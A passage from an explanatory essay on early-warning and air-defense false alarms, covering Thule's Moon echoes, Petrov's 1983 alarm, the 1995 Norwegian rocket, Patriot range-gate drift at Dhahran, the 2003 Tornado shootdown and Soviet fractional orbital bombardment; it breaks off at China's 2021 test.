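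Engineers then built the Moon Gater, a device McManus describes. When the Moon was due to rise in a radar's sector, technicians switched the device on, and it changed the receiver's frequency every 1.5 seconds. A missile's echo returns within a few hundredths of a second, nearly always before the next change. The Moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds, so the receiver had changed frequency by then and did not pick it up.

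### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the system reported one launch and then four more (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). It was a tense period, with both sides deploying or preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles.

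Infrared satellites are usually protected against sunlight by looking only at a narrow band of wavelengths that water absorbs, according to Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons. At these wavelengths, moist air absorbs most of the sunlight reflected up from the ground or a low cloud, but a missile soon climbs above that air. As a second protection, the Oko satellites flew long elliptical orbits from which they saw the missile fields at a very shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space.

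High clouds weaken the first protection because their tops are above most of the water vapor. The shallow view could also make the glare worse. Cloud particles scatter much of the light roughly forward, so a cloud can look very bright to an observer on the side opposite the Sun. It was afternoon over the missile fields, a few days after the autumn equinox, and the Sun, the cloud tops and a satellite were briefly almost in line. An investigation later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from the cloud tops, according to press reports collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

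Clouds were a known problem by 1961, when ODDR&E warned that America's planned infrared satellites would have to prove that they could tell missiles from clouds. The Oko designers had evidently taken precautions against reflected sunlight in general but had not allowed for this alignment.

The main fix was to compare the Oko data with a view from another angle. In 1984 the Soviet Union placed a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. From there the same cloud would not normally line up with the Sun at the same moment, but a burning rocket motor would be visible from both positions. Arms Control Wonk suggests that eliminating false alarms may be an even more important reason to have two satellites watch each place than insuring against the loss of one.

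### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The radar at Olenegorsk, in northwestern Russia, detected a real rocket this time, whereas the earlier anomalies were caused by the Moon and clouds.

Andøya had launched more than 600 research rockets by then, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than any of them. Its planned altitude was 1,500 km, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) explains that the radar crew thought its altitude and the distance it traveled closely matched those of a Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines. The location was also plausible for a submarine launch, because an American submarine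 could have been in the seas off Norway. A single missile made some military sense too, since a high-altitude nuclear explosion could blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

The number of stages fitted less well. A Trident II has three, although a radar crew might have counted the unit that releases its warheads as a fourth, because that unit has its own motor.

Norway had notified neighboring countries about a month in advance. The Nuclear Museum says that the message never reached Russian officials, most likely because of a bureaucratic error, and that nobody told the radar crews. But an official may have filed the letter as another routine notice from Andøya without noticing how much bigger this rocket was. Better delivery would have prevented the alarm if the letter was lost, but if an official overlooked it because hundreds of earlier launches had made such notices routine, the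 crews needed a description of this particular rocket.

Sources disagree about how far the alert went. The US European Command says Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that many consider the incident one of the closest brushes with nuclear war. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Most accounts say the defense minister and the chief of the general staff also activated theirs. Skeptics in Moscow thought Yeltsin was exaggerating to distract people from the war in Chechnya.

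Even if all three men activated their briefcases, that was not an order to fire, because the devices also let leaders confer and authorize a launch only if they choose. Russian officers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. EUCOM's "almost" therefore goes further than the public evidence, though the alarm probably did reach the president.

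Dual phenomenology can reveal a sensor's error, but it would not have identified the Norwegian rocket as harmless. A research rocket has a hot motor and a solid body, as a missile does, so detecting both does not establish the rocket's purpose.

### How many events the Americans sifted

These three alarms are famous because they are rare. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, obtained seven years of conference counts from NORAD:

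| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In total, officers held 17,796 routine conferences and 999 on possible threats, but only six of the more serious threat assessment conferences. According to a 1980 government background paper published by the National Security Archive, duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction. A few lasted long enough, or looked odd enough, for bomber crews to start their engines.

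In March 1980, sensors detected a real Soviet training launch from near the Kuril Islands, but the projection of where one missile would land was wrong. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo, explains that the projected landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Marsh calls all six serious cases, including this one, false alarms and says that the sensor sites had no indication of a launch, which is wrong for at least this case.

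William Odom, the memo's author, had already been through a worse false alarm. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon called to tell him that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had detected the spent rocket body on Hart and Goldwater's list.

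The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributes the growth in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new criteria for calling a conference, so this growth does not show that the system was getting worse. The zeros after 1980 are also hard to interpret, because by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably respond to a threat that a sensor site did not confirm by looking for a computer fault instead of calling a threat assessment conference. Some events that would have counted as serious in 1979 may therefore be missing from the last column.

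Marsh also estimated how often two false alarms would coincide. If they arrive at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance that a second follows within 27 minutes of the first is

1 − e^(−27/525,600) ≈ 0.00005,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. Marsh converts this into an expected wait of at least 19,467 years for an overlap long enough to launch missiles in response. The result depends on the alarms being independent, and a single object can set off several sensors. At Thule the Moon appeared in both fans, and a research rocket could trigger both a satellite and a radar.

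### The rules that false alarms leave behind

After a false alarm, engineers tend to add a rule that would have prevented it. Over the years a system could collect many such rules, each fitted to a past artefact and each discarding some data that might later show a real attack. The fixes after the three incidents only partly follow this pattern.

The Moon Gater fits it least. It might have lost a nearby echo at the moment of each frequency change, but the echoes it consistently rejected had traveled for more than 1.5 seconds, so they came from at least 225,000 km away. No missile aimed at North America flies that far out. McManus remembers that the device also left the receivers slightly out of tune, enough to turn their status lights from green to yellow. The radar may therefore have been a little less sensitive at moonrise, and an enemy could predict when the Moon would rise.

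The second Soviet viewpoint added data and discarded none. It did not make a miss more likely if operators looked harder whenever the satellites disagreed, but if they dismissed every flash that only one satellite detected, they could have missed a real launch outside the other's view.

Advance notice of a research rocket gives the radar crew a rejection rule, which can be narrow. If the crew knows the rocket's size, path and launch period, an attacker would have to imitate all three to benefit. A crew that learned to ignore launches from Andøya would be much easier to fool.

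Soon after the Moon alarm, Thule began reporting threats caused by passing vehicles and test equipment. According to Ray, engineers fitted the vehicles with suppression kits and moved the test equipment into shielded rooms. This stopped the interference at its source, so engineers did not have to make the radar filter out any signals.

A rule written to catch a known fault can also miss it when it recurs. After the faulty chip caused the false alarm of June 3, 1980, technicians changed a computer program to recognize the error if it happened again. When it returned three days later, the program did not immediately identify it, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter. Bomber crews started their engines again.

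The fix that best matches the pattern dates from July 1961. Satellites and their fragments had been setting off alarms at Thule and at the second BMEWS station, in Alaska, and Ray records that engineers installed a modification that stopped satellite data from causing false alarms. This was sensible, because many objects were in orbit by then and none was a weapon. Three months earlier, ODDR&E had advised that "bombs in orbit" need not be taken very seriously, since ordinary missiles with decoys were effective enough. But by the late 1960s the Soviet Union was testing an orbital weapon, which Wainstein and colleagues list among the ways to bypass BMEWS. Ray does not explain how the modification recognized a satellite, but if it rejected anything that appeared to be in orbit, it would have rejected that weapon too.

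## The Patriot failure at Dhahran and how radar tracking gates reject targets

The Moon Gater at Thule rejected echoes that had traveled too far. A tracking radar rejects echoes that are not where its computer predicted the target would be. The prediction is usually good, and without it the radar would have difficulty following a target through clutter. But on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Army Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, looked for an Iraqi Scud missile in the wrong place and did not find it. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

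### How a gate works

A radar receives echoes from its target mixed with echoes from rain, birds, other aircraft and electronic noise. For each new echo, the computer has to decide whether it could have come from the target it is already following. Orguner, in *Target Tracking*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the usual method:

1. From the target's last known position and velocity, the computer predicts where the next echo should appear.
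2. It subtracts the prediction from the position of each new echo. Engineers call this gap the *innovation* and write it ν.
3. It scales the gap by the error it expects in each direction. A gap of 100 m is unremarkable if the prediction is good to 200 m, but large if the prediction is good to 10 m. A matrix, S, holds the expected errors, which come partly from the prediction and partly from the radar's measurements.
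4. It accepts the echo if d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν ≤ γ, where γ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

If the errors in different directions are independent, the formula is simple. Divide the gap in each direction by the standard error in that direction, square the results and add them. Suppose the standard errors are 50 m in distance, 100 m sideways and 100 m in height. For an echo that is 100 m too far away, 150 m to one side and 100 m too high,

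d² = 2² + 1.5² + 1² = 7.25.

A common threshold in three dimensions is γ = 11.34, so the computer accepts this echo. It would reject an echo that was 250 m farther away than predicted but otherwise matched the prediction, because d² would be 25.

The threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. In three dimensions, 99% of such sums are below 11.34, so the gate keeps 99% of the target's true echoes and rejects the other 1%. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the threshold in two dimensions as 9.21 and adds that in dense traffic a gate can cut the candidates for each track from dozens to a handful.

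The 99% holds only if the model is right. Suppose that every prediction is off by the same amount in one direction, and that everything else behaves as the model assumes. The three-dimensional gate then keeps far fewer of the true echoes:

| Constant error in the prediction | True echoes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 2 standard errors | 84% |
| 3 standard errors | 52% |
| 4 standard errors | 18% |
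| 5 standard errors | 3% |

The formula doesn't account for this kind of error, because S describes only the errors the designer expected. Forsling, Julier and Hendeby note in *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) that tracking often degrades unpredictably when the assumed models are too far from the truth, and that checking the models is still an open challenge. A target that turns sharply after the computer makes its prediction can cause the same problem, which is one reason hypersonic gliders are hard to track.

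In Orguner's scheme, an echo outside the gate goes to a separate part of the program, which starts a tentative track in case the echo came from a new object. One common rule keeps the tentative track if another echo falls in its gate on the next scan, and confirms it if echoes fall there on two of the three scans after that. The program also keeps the original track for a while without an echo. The track's predictions become less certain with every missed scan, so S grows and the gate widens, which gives the radar a better chance of finding the target again. If no echo falls inside the gate after a set number of scans, the program deletes the track.

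These second chances work well against random errors. They are weaker against a fault in the model, since the new track may use the same model. A program may also link the first two echoes of a track only if the target could have covered the distance between them at an assumed maximum speed, so an unexpectedly fast object might never get a track at all. (Filters that remove slow objects mattered more in the case of the 2023 balloon.)

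Gating also makes it harder to notice that the model is wrong. Engineers often check a tracker by averaging d² over many echoes, which in two dimensions should give 2 if the model is right. But *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that with a gate designed to keep 95% of true echoes, the average over the accepted echoes is only about 1.69, because the gate has removed the largest values. Software that tunes itself on the accepted echoes will overestimate the radar's accuracy and shrink S, which tightens the gate and rejects more true echoes.

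In Or's simulation of 1,200 tracking runs, this lowered the estimate of the radar's noise to about 80% of its true value. The share of scans with an accepted echo fell slightly, from 93.6% to 91.0%. Or's correction factor is easy to calculate and removes most of the bias, but it assumes that the rejected echoes were ordinary extremes of the expected errors. If they came from something outside the model, the accepted echoes hold little or no evidence of it, so finding it requires examining the rejected ones.

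### The range gate at Dhahran

The main public account of the failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Patriot's designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 mph), and crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, it stayed in fixed positions, often for days, and faced Scuds traveling at about Mach 5 (3,750 mph).

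The radar first searched with its whole beam. If it detected an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a range gate, the area where the object should appear next. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and from then on processed only the part of the beam inside the gate. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student seminar paper (Saǧlam, 2016), the system treated an object that did not appear in the gate as a false detection.

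The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. To get seconds, it multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours the count was 3,600,000, and the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

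GAO calculated how far the gate would move from the target as the error grew. The last column here extends a measurement by the Israeli army, which found that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
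| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The target should be in the center of the range gate. When the gate has shifted by 50%, the target is at its edge, and Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud beyond that point. After 100 hours of operation, the whole gate was well away from the target.

GAO's distances do not quite match its figure of 3,750 mph for the Scud's speed. A shift of 687 m in 0.3433 seconds implies about 2,000 m/s, or nearly 4,500 mph. At 3,750 mph, or 1,676 m/s, the shift would be about 575 m. GAO does not explain the discrepancy, but it has little effect on the conclusion. The Israeli percentage came from a measurement and grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 250% after 100 hours whichever speed is right.

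Iraq fired the Scud early in the evening. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* lists two Patriot batteries within range, one of them out of service. The other, Alpha Battery, had been running for over 100 hours. According to Saǧlam, its operators were expecting the missile because a unit in front of them had tracked it heading for Dhahran, but nothing appeared on their screens. Searching again would probably not have helped, because every new gate would have been off by the same amount. The warhead hit a warehouse the Army was using as a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring about 100 others.

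Officials first attributed the failure to the Scud. Scuds often broke up as they fell, and the press quoted a senior officer as saying that this one had begun to tumble and so "wasn't within the parameters" for an intercept. This was plausible, since a tumbling missile's path is hard to predict, but it attributed the mismatch between the missile and the prediction to the missile, when the prediction could have been wrong.

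### Two inconsistent times

GAO's explanation does not make clear why it should matter how long the system had been running. To predict where a missile will be, a computer needs the time between two radar detections. If it makes the same proportional error in both detection times, nearly all of the error cancels when it subtracts one from the other. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 mm.

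*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) reports that programmers had modified the twenty-year-old software several times to cope with the speed of ballistic missiles. One change was a more accurate routine for converting the clock count into seconds. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer sometimes subtracted an old, less accurate time from a new, more accurate one. The errors no longer canceled, and the computed elapsed time was too long by the whole accumulated error, which was 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The computer therefore placed the gate more than half a kilometer too far along the Scud's path.

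Skeel does not name a source for this, but the arithmetic supports it. If both times had been equally inaccurate, the Israelis could not have measured a 20% shift after eight hours. GAO and Skeel agree on the size of the clock error and its effect on the gate, but GAO does not explain why an error in the total running time affected a calculation over a short interval.

In GAO's account, the failure occurred because an old design lacked the precision for a faster target. Skeel's account implies that the original conversion would have produced almost no drift if the programmers had kept it everywhere, and that changing it in only some places caused the failure. They were right to want more accurate times for faster targets, but the partial change introduced a new error into the calculation used to decide whether a Scud was real.

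Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, works from GAO's report and finds two design faults, the poor representation of time and the use of time since start-up. He argues that correcting either would have prevented the failure. He is right about the first, but Skeel's account weakens his case for the second, because a clock that counts from start-up is harmless here if the program converts both times in the same way. Ladkin also assumes that the battery fired and missed, although GAO says it never engaged the Scud.

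### The warning about long running times

The Army learned of the fault two weeks before the attack:

- February 11. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data. The Israelis had attached external recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided not to, because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down.
- February 16. The office released new software that compensated for the error.
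- February 21. It told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message did not define very long.
- February 23 to 24. The tapes left an American air base and reached Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, but without the highest delivery priority, according to Saǧlam.
- February 25. The Scud hit the barracks.
- February 26. The new software reached Dhahran.

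The office's handling of the Israeli data resembles the decisions before Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War. Officials took the evidence seriously enough to write a correction, but they considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed other users did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They also assumed nobody would run it long enough for tracking to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

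They could have worked out the limit in one line of arithmetic. If the shift is 20% after 8 hours and grows steadily, it reaches 50% after 20 hours. A message telling crews to restart the computer every few hours would have been enough to prevent the failure, because a restart set the clock back to zero and took only 60 to 90 seconds. Each restart would have left a brief gap in coverage, but crews could have chosen when to restart or staggered restarts between batteries. The actual message gave no number of hours that crews could compare with their own running time.

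The Scud at Dhahran was a known type of attack. Iraq had been firing these missiles at Saudi Arabia since January 20, and the Patriot's software contained a description of them, although no Patriot had fought Scuds before that war. The battery failed to track the missile because its own prediction was wrong, so the case is not evidence that radars reject unfamiliar weapons.

The failure is relevant to unfamiliar weapons because a wrong prediction and an unfamiliar target can both produce an echo far outside the gate. The size of the gap does not show which one caused it. Another sensor can help, as dual phenomenology does for strategic warning. At Dhahran, the forward unit's track was good evidence that a missile was coming and that something was wrong with the battery's radar picture. The operators had that evidence, but their display showed nothing they could compare it with.

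### False targets in 1991 and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriots also made the opposite error in the same war, firing at missiles that did not exist. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 false detections between January 18 and 23, 1991. The batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles in response, depending on the report. Stray signals from radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars had entered through the open back of the Patriot's radar, and flawed software processed them as targets. One battery received credit for the war's first Scud intercept on January 18, two days before Iraq fired any Scuds at Saudi Arabia.

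At first the computers decided when to fire. The Army then covered the backs of the radars with makeshift shrouds, changed the software and let the operators decide. The Pentagon found no evidence that Patriots fired at false targets after January 23. The shrouds, like the suppression kits on vehicles at Thule, stopped the interference at its source.

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

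The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer used "very broad" criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles because they were based on the many such missiles available around the world. A Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the Army should have made the criteria much tighter and based them on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the aircraft's IFF had a fault the crew could not see, probably in its power supply. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that might have identified the plane. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could get information about what else was in the air only by relay through a neighboring battery.

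American investigators put more weight on the faulty IFF. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the IFF failure led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The two findings are compatible, since the shootdown required both a silent aircraft and criteria loose enough to match it. But the IFF failure was more predictable than Central Command's emphasis suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, said that the encrypted mode had often performed poorly in exercises. A classification rule that relies on a reply from every friendly aircraft needs to allow for those that cannot reply.

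In the other shootdown, a Patriot classified an allied aircraft as a ballistic missile, and one airman died. The board's public summary blames both losses on IFF, poor sharing of data between air defense systems and a largely automatic way of operating. It does not blame broad criteria, as the British inquiry did for the Tornado. The summary also notes that Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles during about 41,000 allied sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, Patriots may have had millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. At one misclassification per million observations, two million observations would be expected to produce two misclassified aircraft.

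The base rate also explains why the automatic settings suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 war. The board thought the settings would be needed in a heavy attack, when operators would have no time to examine each target. In 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so the board recommended giving operators more control. Even a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew.

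The British recommendation to tighten the criteria makes sense if intelligence about the enemy's weapons is good. But the broad criteria also covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have, which a battery using tighter criteria might have missed. Working IFF and a link to other radars would have protected the Tornado without narrowing the range of missiles the battery could recognize.

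## Fractional orbital bombardment: a weapon that resembles a satellite launch

A real weapon can match the description of something harmless, just as the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 matched the computer's description of a missile. A *fractional orbital bombardment system* (FOBS) is a nuclear missile that enters low orbit, as a satellite does, and brakes to leave orbit before completing one revolution. The Soviet Union had up to 18 of them on duty between 1969 and 1983, and China tested a related weapon in 2021.

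### How the weapon flies

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, described the flight to reporters on November 3, 1967. The transcript is in a White House file that also contains Ginsburgh's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (1967), a memo by a member of the national security staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005) adds some details of the braking. The flight has four parts:

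- Boost. A large rocket puts the warhead into orbit about 100 miles up. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles but is too slow to stay in orbit.
- Coast. The warhead travels around the Earth without power, in whatever direction the attacker chose at launch.
- Braking. The craft turns around and fires an engine against its direction of travel for about a minute.
- Descent. The warhead drops out of orbit and falls much as an ordinary missile's warhead does.

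Nobody tracking the warhead can work out where it will land until the braking burn. McNamara said this burn would occur about three minutes before impact and about 500 miles from the target. Those figures are rough, since an object at orbital speed covers nearly 900 miles in three minutes.

The BMEWS radars faced north because the shortest route from the Soviet Union to the United States crosses the Arctic. A weapon in orbit could take the longer route over the Antarctic and arrive from the south, which the radars did not cover. According to *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program* (Gyűrösi, 2010), the first sign of such an attack would have been the electromagnetic pulse from the exploding bombs.

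The low path shortens radar warning from any direction. A radar's beam travels in a nearly straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides distant objects. For an object at height *h*, with the Earth's radius *R* at 6,371 km, the greatest ground distance at which a radar can detect it is

*R* × arccos(*R* ÷ (*R* + *h*)).

For an object at 1,290 km (800 miles), the peak of an ordinary missile's flight, the radar horizon is about 3,750 km away. At 160 km (100 miles) it is about 1,410 km away, a distance a warhead in orbit covers in roughly three minutes. In *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (August 1967), Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, put the radar horizon at about 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 km), or four minutes of warning. That would be right for an orbit about 280 km up.

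To achieve this surprise, the attacker has to accept a smaller warhead and lower accuracy, because getting into orbit takes extra energy and the flight is long. Hughes expected the weapon to land within 1.5 to 3 nautical miles of its target. That is too inaccurate to destroy a missile in a hardened silo, but would be accurate enough to attack a bomber base or a command center.

### Two years of Soviet tests

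American analysts had named and described this type of weapon before they detected one. In a March 1962 speech quoted in FAS's *R-36O / SL-X-?*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of "global rockets" that could fly around the warning system. In July 1963 US intelligence agencies described a fractional-orbit weapon in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963). They thought ordinary missiles would be cheaper and more effective than orbital weapons. If the Soviets built an orbital system anyway, the agencies expected to see tests at least a year or two before it became accurate and reliable.

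They were about right. Hughes summarized the tests up to August 1967:

- December 1965. The United States detected the first test. Three early flights went to the Kamchatka peninsula, in the Soviet Far East, without entering orbit.
- September 1966. Orbital tests began, and the first two failed.
- January 1967. An orbital test probably succeeded. Two more, in March and May, failed.
- July and August 1967. Three tests in three weeks apparently succeeded, the last of them on August 8.

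He concluded that this was "probably" an orbital weapon. He warned that it could attack some American targets from the south without BMEWS giving any tactical warning (warning of an attack already under way).

Not everyone agreed. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, received a memo on October 17 that set out four explanations: an orbital weapon, an ordinary missile on a low path, experiments on how warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and practice for bringing a spacecraft home from the Moon. Its author thought the last was the most likely. The test rockets flew due east, which gave them a boost from the Earth's rotation, and the author doubted that the same rocket could carry a weapon on the northerly or southerly course needed to reach the United States. The Soviets had also told Britain and Madagascar that they might need to carry out an emergency operation in the Indian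 Ocean, where a spacecraft returning from the Moon could fall short.

The memo's author noted that signals from the last part of the flights matched, or closely resembled, those from warhead tests, but did not think this decisive. It was probably the best evidence available. Such signals are much more likely from a weapon than from a moonship, whereas an eastward launch suits either one, because a test does not have to follow the attack route. (FAS describes the test orbits as near-polar, but the memo gives an inclination of 49.6 degrees, about halfway between equatorial and polar.)

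When McNamara announced the tests on November 3, he said they were more likely than not for a weapon. He also said the evidence had become strong enough only in the past month or two. Six days earlier, he had given President Johnson a different reason for going public, which was that briefings to Congress were starting to leak. Time's *The Space Bomb* added that Washington may have wanted to announce the tests before Moscow could unveil the weapon at the 50th anniversary of the Soviet Revolution.

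Extracts from national estimates, attached to the memo *SS-9 Tests* to Henry Kissinger (Smith, 1970), show that by October 1968 the agencies were less confident that they understood the system. They thought it might be an orbital weapon, an ordinary missile on a low path, or both. They could not say when it would be ready, but the Soviet government formally adopted it less than seven weeks later, according to missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile*. In 1969, the year the first regiment went on duty, the agencies said only that the chance of the Soviets deploying some version of it was better than even.

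Western analysts had made the opposite mistake with another missile, an orbital rocket called the GR-1. The Soviets stopped work on it in 1964 without ever launching it, but they drove it through Red Square in their annual parade. Gyűrösi reports that the analysts were convinced it was in service.

### Telling the weapon from a satellite

The draft announcement McNamara sent to Johnson on October 28 conceded that the weapon might be hard to tell from a satellite until it left orbit. The final statement omitted this, but a reporter asked how the United States would know that a new object in orbit was not just another satellite.

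McNamara replied that one such weapon would be of no value to the Soviets. The United States had about 40 bomber bases, so a useful attack would need too many warheads to be mistaken for satellites. Petrov similarly reasoned in 1983 that five missiles were too few for a real first strike.

Some arithmetic supports McNamara. Another reporter mentioned seven Soviet launches in the past week, or one a day. If launches at that rate came at random times, the expected number in any ten minutes would be 10 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.007. The chance of four more launches within ten minutes of the first would be roughly

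0.007⁴ ÷ 24 ≈ 1 in 10 billion.

Real launches are not randomly timed, but nobody had a peaceful reason to launch five satellites in ten minutes. Ginsburgh imagined a longer attack at about the same rate, one launch every two minutes for about 35 minutes, to keep American missiles pinned in their silos until ordinary missiles could take over. Those launches would also have been far too many to pass for satellite launches.

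The argument is weaker for a small attack. American planners thought the Soviets might use the weapon against command centers around Washington ahead of the main strike, and one or two warheads might be enough. A warning crew that had learned to treat every lone object in orbit as a satellite would have ignored such an attack.

Officials also argued about whether the weapon was legally a satellite. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and McNamara said that a fractional orbit did not count. Welsh disagreed, saying that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it never completes the circle. Whatever the treaty's drafters meant, Welsh was right about the physics, because the warhead is a satellite until it brakes. An unusually low orbit might be a clue, but observers cannot tell from the path alone that the object will come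 down on a target.

### Detecting the launch instead

The United States responded by using over-the-horizon radar to detect the rocket as it took off, when neither the southern route nor the low path could hide it. This kind of radar bounces radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. The Air Force's version, 440L, had transmitters and receivers on opposite sides of the Soviet Union, and a rising rocket disturbed the signal between them.

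The preparation was probably less orderly than McNamara suggested when he said that the United States had foreseen the threat years before and developed this radar for exactly this purpose. In August, Hughes had written that the Pentagon's program did not yet include a system for detecting such an attack at launch. A Royal Air Force veteran recalls in *Over Horizon Radar* that people found 440L could detect the weapon and then rushed the radar into service. McNamara also said that it had been a test system for years and had become operational only in the previous 60 days.

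The White House staff disagreed about how well it worked. Spurgeon Keeny, another member of the national security staff, reported that it had detected 105 of 109 launches. Against a missile similar to the orbital weapon, it had detected 18 of 20 launches by day and 13 of 18 at night, fast enough to give warning. He expected that by February 1968 there would be 90% confidence of detecting a single launch, and much higher confidence against several. Ginsburgh answered that "high" confidence in nuclear strategy usually meant better than 97%, and that the night figure was only about 70%.

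Keeny's point about multiple launches depends on the misses being independent. If each of ten night launches had a 28% chance of escaping detection, the chance of all ten escaping would be 0.28¹⁰, or about 3 in a million. But the radar relied on the ionosphere, which changes at night and during solar storms. If those conditions hid one launch, they might well have hidden the rest.

Warning time was also tight. McNamara told reporters to expect roughly 15 minutes (Time reported 30), and Ginsburgh estimated 11 to 16. The bombers on alert needed 15 minutes to get away.

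Infrared satellites followed in the early 1970s. They could detect the heat of a launch whichever way the rocket then turned, but not whether the rocket carried a warhead. The launch location was not much help, since the 18 silos were at Tyuratam, where the Soviet Union also launched spacecraft. If the weapon came from the south, the BMEWS radars could not confirm the satellites' report, so a crew that relied on those radars for dual phenomenology might have treated a real attack as an artefact.

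New radars in Massachusetts and California later widened coverage, and Gyűrösi thinks they made the weapon useless in its original role. The Air Force added two more, in Georgia and Texas, in the 1980s, then closed them after the Cold War, which left the south less well covered again.

By then the Soviet Union had retired the weapon. Submarines could fire from close to the American coast with even less warning, and the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 required the Soviets to give up the orbital missiles. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments largely followed it. The last of the missiles left service in January or February 1983.

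### China's test in 2021

On October 16, 2021, the Financial Times reported that China had flown a hypersonic glide vehicle (HGV) around the world. An HGV is a maneuvering craft that glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Bugos (2021), in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*, summarizes the newspaper's account, and American officials later confirmed much of it:

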